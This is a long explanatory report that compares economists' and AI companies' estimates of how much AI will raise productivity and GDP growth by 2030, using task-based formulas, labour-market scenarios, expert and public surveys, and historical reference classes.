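Most of these models rely on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When something becomes cheaper to produce, total factor productivity (TFP) in the whole economy rises by the percentage fall in its cost multiplied by its share of GDP. If payroll processing makes up 2 percent of GDP and its cost falls by 10 percent, TFP rises by 0.2 percent.

The theorem doesn't require a forecaster to know where the freed workers go next, because resources in a competitive economy are worth about the same in one use as in another. This holds only for small changes. A very large fall in cost also changes how much people spend on each task, so the original shares no longer apply.

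For AI, Acemoglu multiplies four numbers:

gain in TFP = exposed tasks' share of GDP × share of those tasks on which AI is profitable × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs.

The last number is there because AI saves workers' time but not the cost of their offices and equipment. With Acemoglu's inputs, the gain over ten years is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula:

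0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The ratios in the table come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that lets readers enter their own numbers. The last column shows what Acemoglu's estimate of the ten-year gain would be if he changed only that input to Aghion and Bunel's value.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's gain with this change |
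|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share on which AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |

Exposure makes the most difference. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of individual tasks, while Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study that rated the abilities each occupation needs. Rating abilities probably overstates exposure, since a job can depend on reading and reasoning and still include many tasks that AI can't do. A second study of individual tasks found 18.5 percent in rich countries, close to Acemoglu's figure. But all these ratings date from 2023, before agents could complete long pieces of work, so 20 percent is probably too low for the next ten years.

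Both figures for profitability come from one study of computer vision, which found that replacing workers' visual inspection with AI would be profitable for American firms in only 23 percent of the tasks where it was possible. Acemoglu kept that share fixed for a decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would keep falling at their recent rate of 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent after ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 percent. Some increase is much more plausible than none, but neither Acemoglu's figure nor Aghion and Bunel's is based on evidence about language models.

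Acemoglu estimated the cost saving by averaging the results of the experiments on writing and customer support. Aghion and Bunel used a higher figure for customer support, measured a few months after the rollout, and added the trial in which programmers wrote a web server. Acemoglu had left that trial out because its task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel also treated a 25 percent rise in output per hour as a 25 percent cut in labour costs, when the cut would be 20 percent (1 − 1/1.25).

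The labour shares differ mainly because the economists worked from different drafts of Acemoglu's paper. In April 2024 Acemoglu put the ten-year gain at 0.71 percent, which the formula gives with a labour share of 0.57. Aghion and Bunel kept that labour share, but Acemoglu lowered the gain to 0.66 percent in a later version.

These models multiply their inputs, so moderate optimism about each one produces a very optimistic result. When Aghion and Bunel combined the lowest plausible values, they got 0.07 percentage points a year; with the highest, they got 1.24. Their estimate of 0.68 is one reasonable choice within that range, but half that figure would also be reasonable.

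### Hard-to-learn tasks and missing channels

Acemoglu argues that even 0.66 percent is too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. On other tasks, such as advising a firm on whether to enter a new market, the right decision depends heavily on circumstances, and no objective measure shows afterwards whether it was right. AI has less to learn from in such cases, so Acemoglu expects smaller savings and lowers his estimate to under 0.53 percent.

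AI has since become much better at difficult work, including day-long software projects and famous mathematical problems. This only partly answers Acemoglu, because software tests and proof checkers provide the objective measure that his hard tasks lack. His distinction still looks useful, but AI has been able to learn more of the valuable work than he expected. The adjustment for hard tasks lowers his estimate by only a fifth, and choosing a different figure for exposure changes it far more.

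A more serious objection is that Acemoglu's headline figure leaves out two effects that his own model includes. AI can improve tasks that machines already do, such as detecting card fraud, and it can create new tasks and products. He expected generative AI to affect different tasks from those that earlier software had automated, and he warned that some new tasks, such as designing online manipulation, could do more harm than good. Those are reasons to expect smaller gains from these effects, but they don't justify setting the gains to zero.

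Aghion and Bunel also say their estimate could be too high, because a few large technology companies could keep out new competitors. These companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs. Some economists blame the dominance of such companies for part of the productivity slowdown after the early 2000s.

### Estimates from banks, governments and an AI company

In 2023 the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani forecast that AI would add roughly 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. That isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's figure, which is for TFP, because labour productivity also rises when firms invest in more equipment. Haskel and Corrado list Acemoglu's estimate as 0.12 points of labour productivity, nearly twice his TFP figure. The same ratio would put Goldman Sachs's forecast at about 0.8 points of TFP, close to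 Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

OECD economists apply the task formula to each industry and then allow for what industries buy from one another. *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) updated the adoption figures and widened the range to 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries with large finance and technology industries, such as the United States and Britain. The estimated gains in several other G7 countries were up to 50 percent smaller. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.3 to 0.7 points for American TFP alone.

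The OECD repeated the upper figure of 1.3 points in a 2026 report, which the economics blog Conversable Economist summarises. To reach it, AI would have to spread as fast as mobile phones did and become more capable. With slow adoption, the gain across the G7 would be 0.2 to 0.4 points.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption path based on that of earlier technologies. It projects that AI will raise TFP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The gain is permanent, but most of the extra growth comes in the first decades. According to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, the Congressional Budget Office's allowance of 0.1 percentage points a year is also for TFP and reflects both investment in AI and its use.

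Anthropic's estimate is much higher, at 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) notes that this estimate uses the same accounting framework as Acemoglu's but takes its inputs from records of how people use Claude. One Anthropic study of conversations with Claude implied that people worked about five times as fast with it. Korinek and colleagues, who also work with Anthropic, start from a saving only about a quarter as large in logarithms, based on evidence from field trials and leading firms. That makes the top of Anthropic's range hard to accept.

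| Estimate | Date | Measure | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | Labour productivity | About 1.5 |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | TFP | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | TFP | 0.68 |
| OECD, first estimate | 2024 | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| OECD, United States | 2025 | TFP | 0.3–0.7 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | TFP | 0.15, average to 2035 |
| Congressional Budget Office | February 2026 | TFP | 0.1 |
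| Anthropic, from use of Claude | By March 2026 | Productivity | 0.7–1.8 |

These estimates aren't independent, because most of them use Acemoglu's formula and several rely on the same experiments. Jonathan Haskel and Carol Corrado instead projected AI's effect from investment in software, data and other intangible assets. Their central estimate, according to an abstract published by the research institute MS2Discovery, is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. The American figure is within the OECD's range, which mildly supports the task-based method.

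### Three scenarios for 2030

The four-number formula can't show what happens to people whose tasks AI takes over. Korinek and colleagues' model from September 2026 adds a labour market, so one set of assumptions gives figures for output, wages and unemployment. The model starts from mid-2026, when AI could affect an estimated 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people used it 10 percent of the times those tasks came up, and it uses assumed values for 2030.

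| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Occasions on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Uses in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search in the other group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

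The last row describes how hard it is to change occupation. The model has two groups of workers. The first group, made up of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, holds 62 percent of jobs, and AI affects only this group's tasks. The second group includes builders, drivers, cooks and care workers. As AI makes the economy richer, demand for the second group's work grows, so people who lose office jobs need to move into the second group's occupations.

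In ordinary times, few people move from one group to the other. Korinek and colleagues found that, among unemployed people who found work, 19 percent of those from the first group took a job in the second, and 11 percent of those from the second took a job in the first. From this they estimate that looking for work in the other group is 17 percent as effective as looking in one's own. They assume lower percentages in the two larger scenarios, partly because managers and professionals switch groups much less often than sales and office staff, and partly because so many people would be looking at once.

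Two other frictions slow the adjustment. Each month, employers in growing occupations advertise only some of the jobs they need to fill. Office wages also fall slowly: each year they close half the gap to the level at which everyone would have a job. Until wages have fallen far enough, firms lay people off.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
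| GDP growth that year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Office and professional wages, compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, office and professional workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

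Korinek and colleagues compare their substantial scenario with several earlier forecasts, including those of Goldman Sachs and the Penn Wharton Budget Model. The Penn Wharton forecast is a poor match because it puts GDP only 1.5 percent higher by 2035, which is below even the modest scenario's figure for 2030.

In the substantial scenario, labour's share of income falls by about four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, total income rises by a third but workers' share of it falls by a quarter, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital receive all of the increase. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep office and professional workers' total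 income where it would have been without AI.

The unemployment figures are much less certain than the GDP figures, even if every assumption about the technology is right, because they depend on how fast wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that economists disagree about this. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, office wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of office workers would be unemployed. If half of the wage gap took seven years to close, office wages would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of office workers would be unemployed. GDP would be 29 to 37 percent higher in either case.

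The model also leaves out some of the harm to people who change occupation, because it assumes they immediately earn the full wage of the group they join. Displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay. The model also omits recessions and robots. Robots would extend automation to the second group's jobs, which in the model are a refuge.

### Why GDP rises more than TFP

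GDP rises more than TFP in every scenario because AI also leads firms to invest. Growth in GDP is roughly

TFP growth + capital's share × growth in capital + labour's share × growth in employment.

In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger and employment about 0.8 percent lower than they would be without AI. Capital's average share of income is about 42 percent. GDP therefore rises by 3.1 + 0.42 × 13.8 − 0.58 × 0.8, or about 8.4 percent, close to the model's 8.3.

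Firms invest more for two reasons. Any gain in efficiency makes new equipment more profitable, whether or not AI replaces anyone. Automation also increases the need for equipment, because machines take over work that people used to do without them. Those workers move to other jobs, so the economy has the output of both the machines and the workers. The second effect depends on how many tasks AI automates rather than how much it saves on each, so even automation that barely cuts costs can raise GDP if enough capital is available.

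The weakest part of the forecast is the amount of capital it requires. Without AI, the model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 times GDP, so raising it by 13.8 percent would take about half a year's GDP, or roughly $16 trillion. Investing that much between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would take more than $4 trillion a year. In Carollo and colleagues' middle scenario, data-centre investment reaches an annual rate of only about $880 billion by the end of 2027.

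Korinek and colleagues acknowledge assuming more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They reason that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and firms can build in a year or two. If the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly, GDP would be 6.4 percent higher than without AI instead of 8.3 percent, and the average wage would be 1.6 percent lower instead of 2.1 percent higher. With no extra capital, GDP would rise by no more than TFP, about 3 percent. The published GDP figures therefore look too high for 2030 even if AI spreads as the scenarios assume.

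Part of the extra GDP also goes to replacing worn-out equipment. At the model's depreciation rate of 5 percent a year, replacing the additional capital in the substantial scenario takes about 2.4 percent of GDP annually. That leaves a gain closer to 6 percent, or less if the capital is mostly AI chips, which become obsolete much faster.

### Bottlenecks

Larger gains depend on how easily the economy can replace the tasks that AI doesn't speed up. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage rise in the use of one task relative to another when its relative cost falls by 1 percent. At zero, one task can't replace another. Below one, a task that becomes cheaper takes up a smaller share of spending, because its use rises proportionally less than its price falls.

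Suppose that two halves of the economy's tasks cost the same at first, and AI cuts the cost of one half to a fraction *c* of its old level. Workers can move freely to the other half. If the elasticity is *σ*, output per worker rises by a factor of

1 / (0.5 × *c*^(1−*σ*) + 0.5)^(1/(1−*σ*)).

When *σ* is exactly one, the formula becomes 1/√*c*.

| Elasticity | Cost falls to a tenth | Cost falls to a hundredth | Tasks become free |
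|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5 times | 51 times | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, making half of all tasks free raises output per worker only fourfold. Once the cost of those tasks has fallen to a hundredth of its original level, they make up 9 percent of spending. The other 91 percent goes to work that AI hasn't improved, so further cost cuts hardly help.

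Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5, a value that goes back to a study of only three broad occupational groups. Other estimates range from below one to above one. The choice makes little difference in the substantial scenario, where bottlenecks lower the gain in TFP only from 3.2 percent to 2.9 percent. It would matter far more in a forecast for 2040 or 2050 in which AI does half of all work at almost no cost.

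Growth can be very fast even with strong bottlenecks. If output per worker quadrupled over twenty years, it would grow by about 7 percent a year, more than three times the average growth in US output per hour since 1947.

### When AI does the research

Some models produce much faster growth because AI also does research. Better technology then leads to more research, which improves the technology again. Korinek and colleagues cite a 2019 model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which output can become infinite in a finite time, and a 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Korinek and others in which automated research makes growth accelerate explosively.

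The basic equation is

growth rate of technology = constant × research effort ÷ technology^3.1.

The exponent, from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, means that ideas become harder to find. To keep technology growing at the same rate, research effort has to rise by 3.1 percent for every 1 percent improvement in technology. This matches the postwar record, in which American research effort grew by about 3 percent a year and TFP by about 1 percent.

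Better technology might increase the number of AI researchers, though it doesn't by itself increase the number of human ones. It could make algorithms more efficient and chips cheaper, and raise the income available to spend on both. Suppose that each doubling of technology increases research effort sixteenfold. Constant growth would need only an 8.6-fold increase (2^3.1), so technology grows about 1.9 times as fast after each doubling. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes 5.4 and the third 2.9, and the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 22 years. If research effort only quadruples with each doubling, the growth rate falls by more than half each time.

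Some limit that the equation leaves out, such as energy or materials, would eventually stop the acceleration, because no real quantity can become infinite. Growth could still become extraordinarily fast before then, depending on how strongly better technology increases research effort. We can't determine that using data from a period when people did nearly all the research.

Korinek and colleagues find that this channel adds very little by 2030. In their model, research receives a fixed share of GDP, so AI increases research only as much as it increases GDP. In the extreme scenario, research effort is about a third higher in 2030, and the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent that year instead of 1.67 percent. This difference arises only towards the end of the period, so it has no time to accumulate. If research effort stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10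 percent larger, but that would take decades.

This result follows largely from the assumption about how AI affects research. In the model, AI makes researchers more productive only by making the whole economy richer, and new ideas don't improve AI. Korinek and colleagues say the savings per task they assume already include any gains from AI improving itself, so the extreme scenario may include some of this feedback indirectly.

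The effect would be much larger if AI made half of all research tasks free and the elasticity between research tasks were also 0.5. Effective research effort would then rise fourfold, as in the table. In Korinek and colleagues' equations, the stock of ideas would be about 12 percent larger after three years, raising TFP by about 7 percent. That is more than twice the gain from all of AI's other effects in the substantial scenario.

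The fourfold increase assumes that researchers can quickly shift to the tasks AI can't do, many of which involve laboratories and physical equipment. Aghion and Bunel give the example of GNoME, an AI system that suggests new materials. Scientists still have to make and test the materials, and firms then need time to turn the successful ones into products. Even if AI transformed research in 2027, much of the resulting growth would probably come after 2030.

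## What economists, forecasters and the public expect by 2030

The median economist in a large survey expects US GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2030, barely above its recent rate of 2.4 percent, although most of those surveyed think AI will become far more capable by then. Task-based models can't settle how much AI will raise growth, because their results depend on inputs that someone has to choose. Surveys show which inputs informed people would choose and where they disagree.

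### Who took part and what they forecast

Karger and colleagues ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They used answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy), 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and 401 members of the public. The questions took about eight hours to answer, and experts earned $100 an hour.

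Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, more often European and less published in top journals than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. They weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to correct for some of these differences.

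The survey described three levels of capability that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can slowly unload a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and manage business projects lasting several days. Self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
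- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work. No freelance programmer does better, research that took years takes months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

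The table gives each group's median answers. Labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
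| Participation, start of 2030 | 61% | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 59% | 60% | 59% | 61% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–49, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The economists' widely quoted forecast of 3.5 percent growth is for the late 2040s, not 2030. The paper's figure of about 4 percent is for the same period but combines economists' forecasts with those of AI experts.

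Economists expect total factor productivity to grow by 1.2 percent a year to 2030, or 2.0 percent if AI progress is rapid. Their GDP forecast is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which were close to 2 percent. They are much less certain about the rapid scenario, in which the median economist saw a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1.2 percent and the same chance of growth above 5.5 percent.

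Economists expect labor force participation in 2030 to be about 2.2 percentage points lower if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. The difference equals roughly 6 million of today's 270 million American adults. Economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent even with rapid progress, compared with 5 percent overall, so most of these people would stop looking for work.

If progress is rapid, they expect participation to fall to 55 percent by 2050, with AI responsible for about 10 million lost jobs. Without weighting, the forecast was 58 percent.

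The survey showed respondents charts of past growth, which may have drawn their forecasts towards past rates. But a second group of economists gave similar answers in February 2026, when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used a shorter version of the survey. They put the chance of rapid progress at 20 percent, twice the first group's median, and still forecast growth of 2.5 percent overall and 3.0 percent if progress is rapid. Computer scientists on the panel forecast 5.0 percent in the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a later wave, in which the panel's forecasts suggested that rapid progress could double GDP growth in advanced economies.

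### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts in 2025 and concluded that people who forecast very fast growth differ from those who forecast a small gain mainly because they expect more capable AI, not because they disagree about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking everyone about the same scenarios and concluded the opposite, that people disagree mainly about how AI of a given capability would affect the economy.

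The examples below show how the two kinds of disagreement differ. An economist's overall forecast is the average of the growth they expect with and without rapid progress, weighted by the chance they give each. The first two rows use an illustration from the paper, and the last two use invented numbers closer to the survey's results.

| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
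|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| C | 20% | 4.5% | 3% | 3.3% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 2% | 2.1% |

A and B's forecasts are 1.6 percentage points apart. If both put the chance of rapid AI progress at 25 percent, the gap would shrink to 0.2 points, so they disagree mainly about how likely that progress is. C and D disagree mainly about the economy, since their forecasts are 1.2 points apart and would still be 1.1 points apart if both put the chance of rapid progress at 15 percent.

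Real forecasters are also uncertain about their own answers. Karger and colleagues therefore asked each one for a low, middle and high forecast, and combined these into an overall spread of possible outcomes. They then divided its variance, a standard measure of spread, into four parts. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030, the results were:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
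|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the chance of each scenario | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects therefore explains about fifty times as much of the variance as disagreement about its progress does. The pattern was similar for labor force participation, unemployment, household income and wealth inequality.

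The last figure is so small partly because economists expect rapid progress to have little effect on growth. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 20 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 7 percent or less. Their answers imply that rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, so that 13-point difference in probability changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If they expected rapid progress to bring growth of 15 percent, the same difference would change the forecast by more than 1.5 points.

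The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which is likelier as disagreement about the economy. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of anywhere from 17 to 60 percent. Economists forecast growth of 2.0 percent in the slow scenario and 2.6 percent in the moderate one, so that range of probabilities could move a forecast by about a quarter of a percentage point. The overall forecasts of the middle half of economists spanned one percentage point, so the finding probably holds, but the ratio of fifty to one is too high.

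Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have imagined different AI systems under the same label. Judging by the written answers, those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed better software and slower robots.

Cunningham may still be right about the wider debate, because the survey probably didn't include people with the most extreme expectations. But even AI experts who were told to assume rapid progress forecast growth of only 3.7 percent to 2030, so expecting highly capable AI doesn't by itself lead people to forecast explosive growth.

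### Which thresholds AI has already passed

By December 2026, four years before the scenarios' deadline, AI had passed some of the thresholds for mental work but few of those for robots.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals had completed for paying clients, including design, video and software work. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

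AI is further ahead in software, where the best models already meet the slow scenario's threshold for one-day jobs. Some projects go well beyond the moderate scenario's five days. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. But one supervised success doesn't show that AI can do almost all five-day jobs alone.

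| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software | Half of one-day jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any freelancer | Past slow, partly moderate |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Fast improvements in areas such as solar cells | Years of work in months or days | Partly rapid in mathematics, much less elsewhere |
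| Driving | Not everywhere | Anywhere a person can drive | Off-road too, and far safer than people | Slow |
| Housework | Coffee and dishes in some homes, slowly | The same in any US home, as fast as most people | Any home in the world, with plumbing repairs | Slow at most |

AI's progress has been most uneven in research. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, but OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 the company posted manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. The rapid scenario also requires advances such as new energy-storage materials and personalised cancer cures, and AI has no comparable record in those areas.

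Reliability is another obstacle. *Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 paper by Google researchers, reported that the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. They averaged only 86 percent when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly every time.

The limits of current robots are the main reason to hesitate before ruling out the slow scenario. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities but can't go everywhere a person can drive, and no one has yet demonstrated a household robot that can work in any home as quickly as a person.

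Even ruling out the slow scenario would raise the economists' growth forecast only from 2.5 to 2.8 percent a year. This assumes that the slow scenario's 39 percent probability is split between the other two in proportion to their existing probabilities, making them 77 and 23 percent likely, and it uses the economists' own growth forecast for each (0.77 × 2.6 + 0.23 × 3.3). Faster AI progress therefore gives these economists little reason to expect a boom unless they also change their minds about how AI affects the economy.

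### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues commissioned a Morning Consult poll of 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | AI can already do it | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write routine business emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
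| Build and maintain a software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
| Run a small online business without employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, and people to use it for 40 percent of the work it could do. They expected it to cut the time for a suitable task by a third. They thought someone who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find work in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal job search. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on suitable tasks, while 49 percent expected it to save at least half.

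Korinek and colleagues then entered each person's answers into their economic model. The median result was very close to their substantial scenario, with unemployment of 4.6 percent in 2030 and GDP 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* rounds the GDP gain to 10 percent and unemployment to about 5 percent, and reports that around 10 percent of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

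The model calculated these figures from respondents' answers to questions about tasks and job searches, so they aren't the public's own economic forecasts. The results cover only the 3,259 people (30 percent) who answered all five groups of questions. The model used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey didn't ask about, which helps explain why the results are so similar.

People forecast much lower growth when asked about it directly. An extra 8.6 percent of GDP over five years would add about 1.7 points to annual growth, bringing it to roughly 3.7 percent, while the public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast 2.4 percent. The samples and dates differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the model's assumption that firms can obtain a great deal of extra capital by 2030.

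### How forecasts made since 2023 are doing

Economists' forecasts for 2030 can't be checked yet, but newer data show whether the economy is moving in the direction they expected. The table compares their median forecasts in Karger and colleagues' survey with the latest figures available for this report.

| | Starting figure | Forecast for 2030 | If progress is rapid | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
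| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | About 59% | 62% (February 2026) |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 53% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 6.3% (spring 2026) |
| Labour productivity growth a year | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.1% (year to third quarter of 2026) |

Productivity growth and AI use are both close to the economists' main forecast. If AI use kept growing at its pace since late 2024, it would reach about 12 percent of work hours by the start of 2030, half the figure for the rapid-progress scenario.

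Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* puts workers' share of output at 53 percent, a record low. If that figure uses the same measure as the survey of economists, the share has fallen much faster than they expected and is already below their forecast for 2030. But the share had been falling for decades, so the drop isn't good evidence of an effect from AI.

In November 2023 Goldman Sachs economists predicted that AI would start to have a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027. That looks reasonable so far, since national statistics to late 2026 show no clear gain from using AI, although building data centres has already added to GDP. Their better-known forecast, from March 2023, was that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the ten years after widespread adoption. That forecast is harder to check because it has no fixed deadline.

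Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. The forecast was too early for the software industry as a whole but much closer for Anthropic itself. The company reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of its code contributions in September, a year after the first deadline.

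Even where AI writes most of the code, people do much of the work around it. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. A forecast that AI will write most code can therefore come true long before programmers become unnecessary.

In May 2025 Amodei also warned that AI could push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, or by May 2030. Unemployment would have to rise very quickly to reach that range. Between 2022 and 2026 it rose by less than one percentage point even in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists' median forecast for 2030 is 5 percent, and 10 percent is about two standard deviations above that in their combined forecasts.

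Only the extreme scenario among Korinek and colleagues' three reaches Amodei's range, with unemployment of 11.9 percent in 2030. Because the scenarios barely differ before 2028, low unemployment today is weak evidence against his warning. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

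## How far the historical record should guide estimates for AI

The three scenarios for 2030 add about 0.1 to 2 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP). How much weight each deserves depends largely on whether AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Steam, electricity and computers took decades to reach their full effect, and many forecasts of rapid change were wrong. But AI differs from those technologies in ways that could help it take full effect sooner.

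### Comparable cases first, details second

Reference-class forecasting starts with what happened in comparable cases and then adjusts for what is special about the case at hand. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the procedure in the 1970s, because people who plan from the details of their own project tend to overlook how similar projects turned out. A simple version is

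forecast = class average + reliability × (detailed estimate − class average).

Reliability is 0 if detailed estimates have never predicted anything and 1 if they have always been right. Suppose comparable technologies added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth in their first decade, and a detailed study of AI predicts 1.0. With a reliability of 0.25, the forecast is 0.2 + 0.25 × (1.0 − 0.2), or 0.4 percentage points a year. Nobody has measured the reliability of such studies, but the record of past forecasts suggests that it is well below 1.

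The choice of cases can matter even more than the adjustment.

| Reference class | What happened | Implied boost to productivity growth by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and electricity, from first sale | Almost no effect in the first decade | Close to zero |
| Computers, from the microprocessor in 1971 | 0.68 points a year in 1974–90 | About 0.7 points |
| Office software | Software and telecoms equipment together added roughly 0.2 points in 1974–90 | About 0.2 points at most |
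| All inventions that people expected to transform the economy | Many disappointed, as nuclear power did | Less than for the successes alone |
| Great accelerations in economic history | Growth became many times faster | Enormous, if another one has begun |

Nobody has a complete list of inventions that people once expected to transform the economy. If one in five of them had contributed as much as computers did early on and the rest had added nothing, the average contribution would be only 0.14 points.

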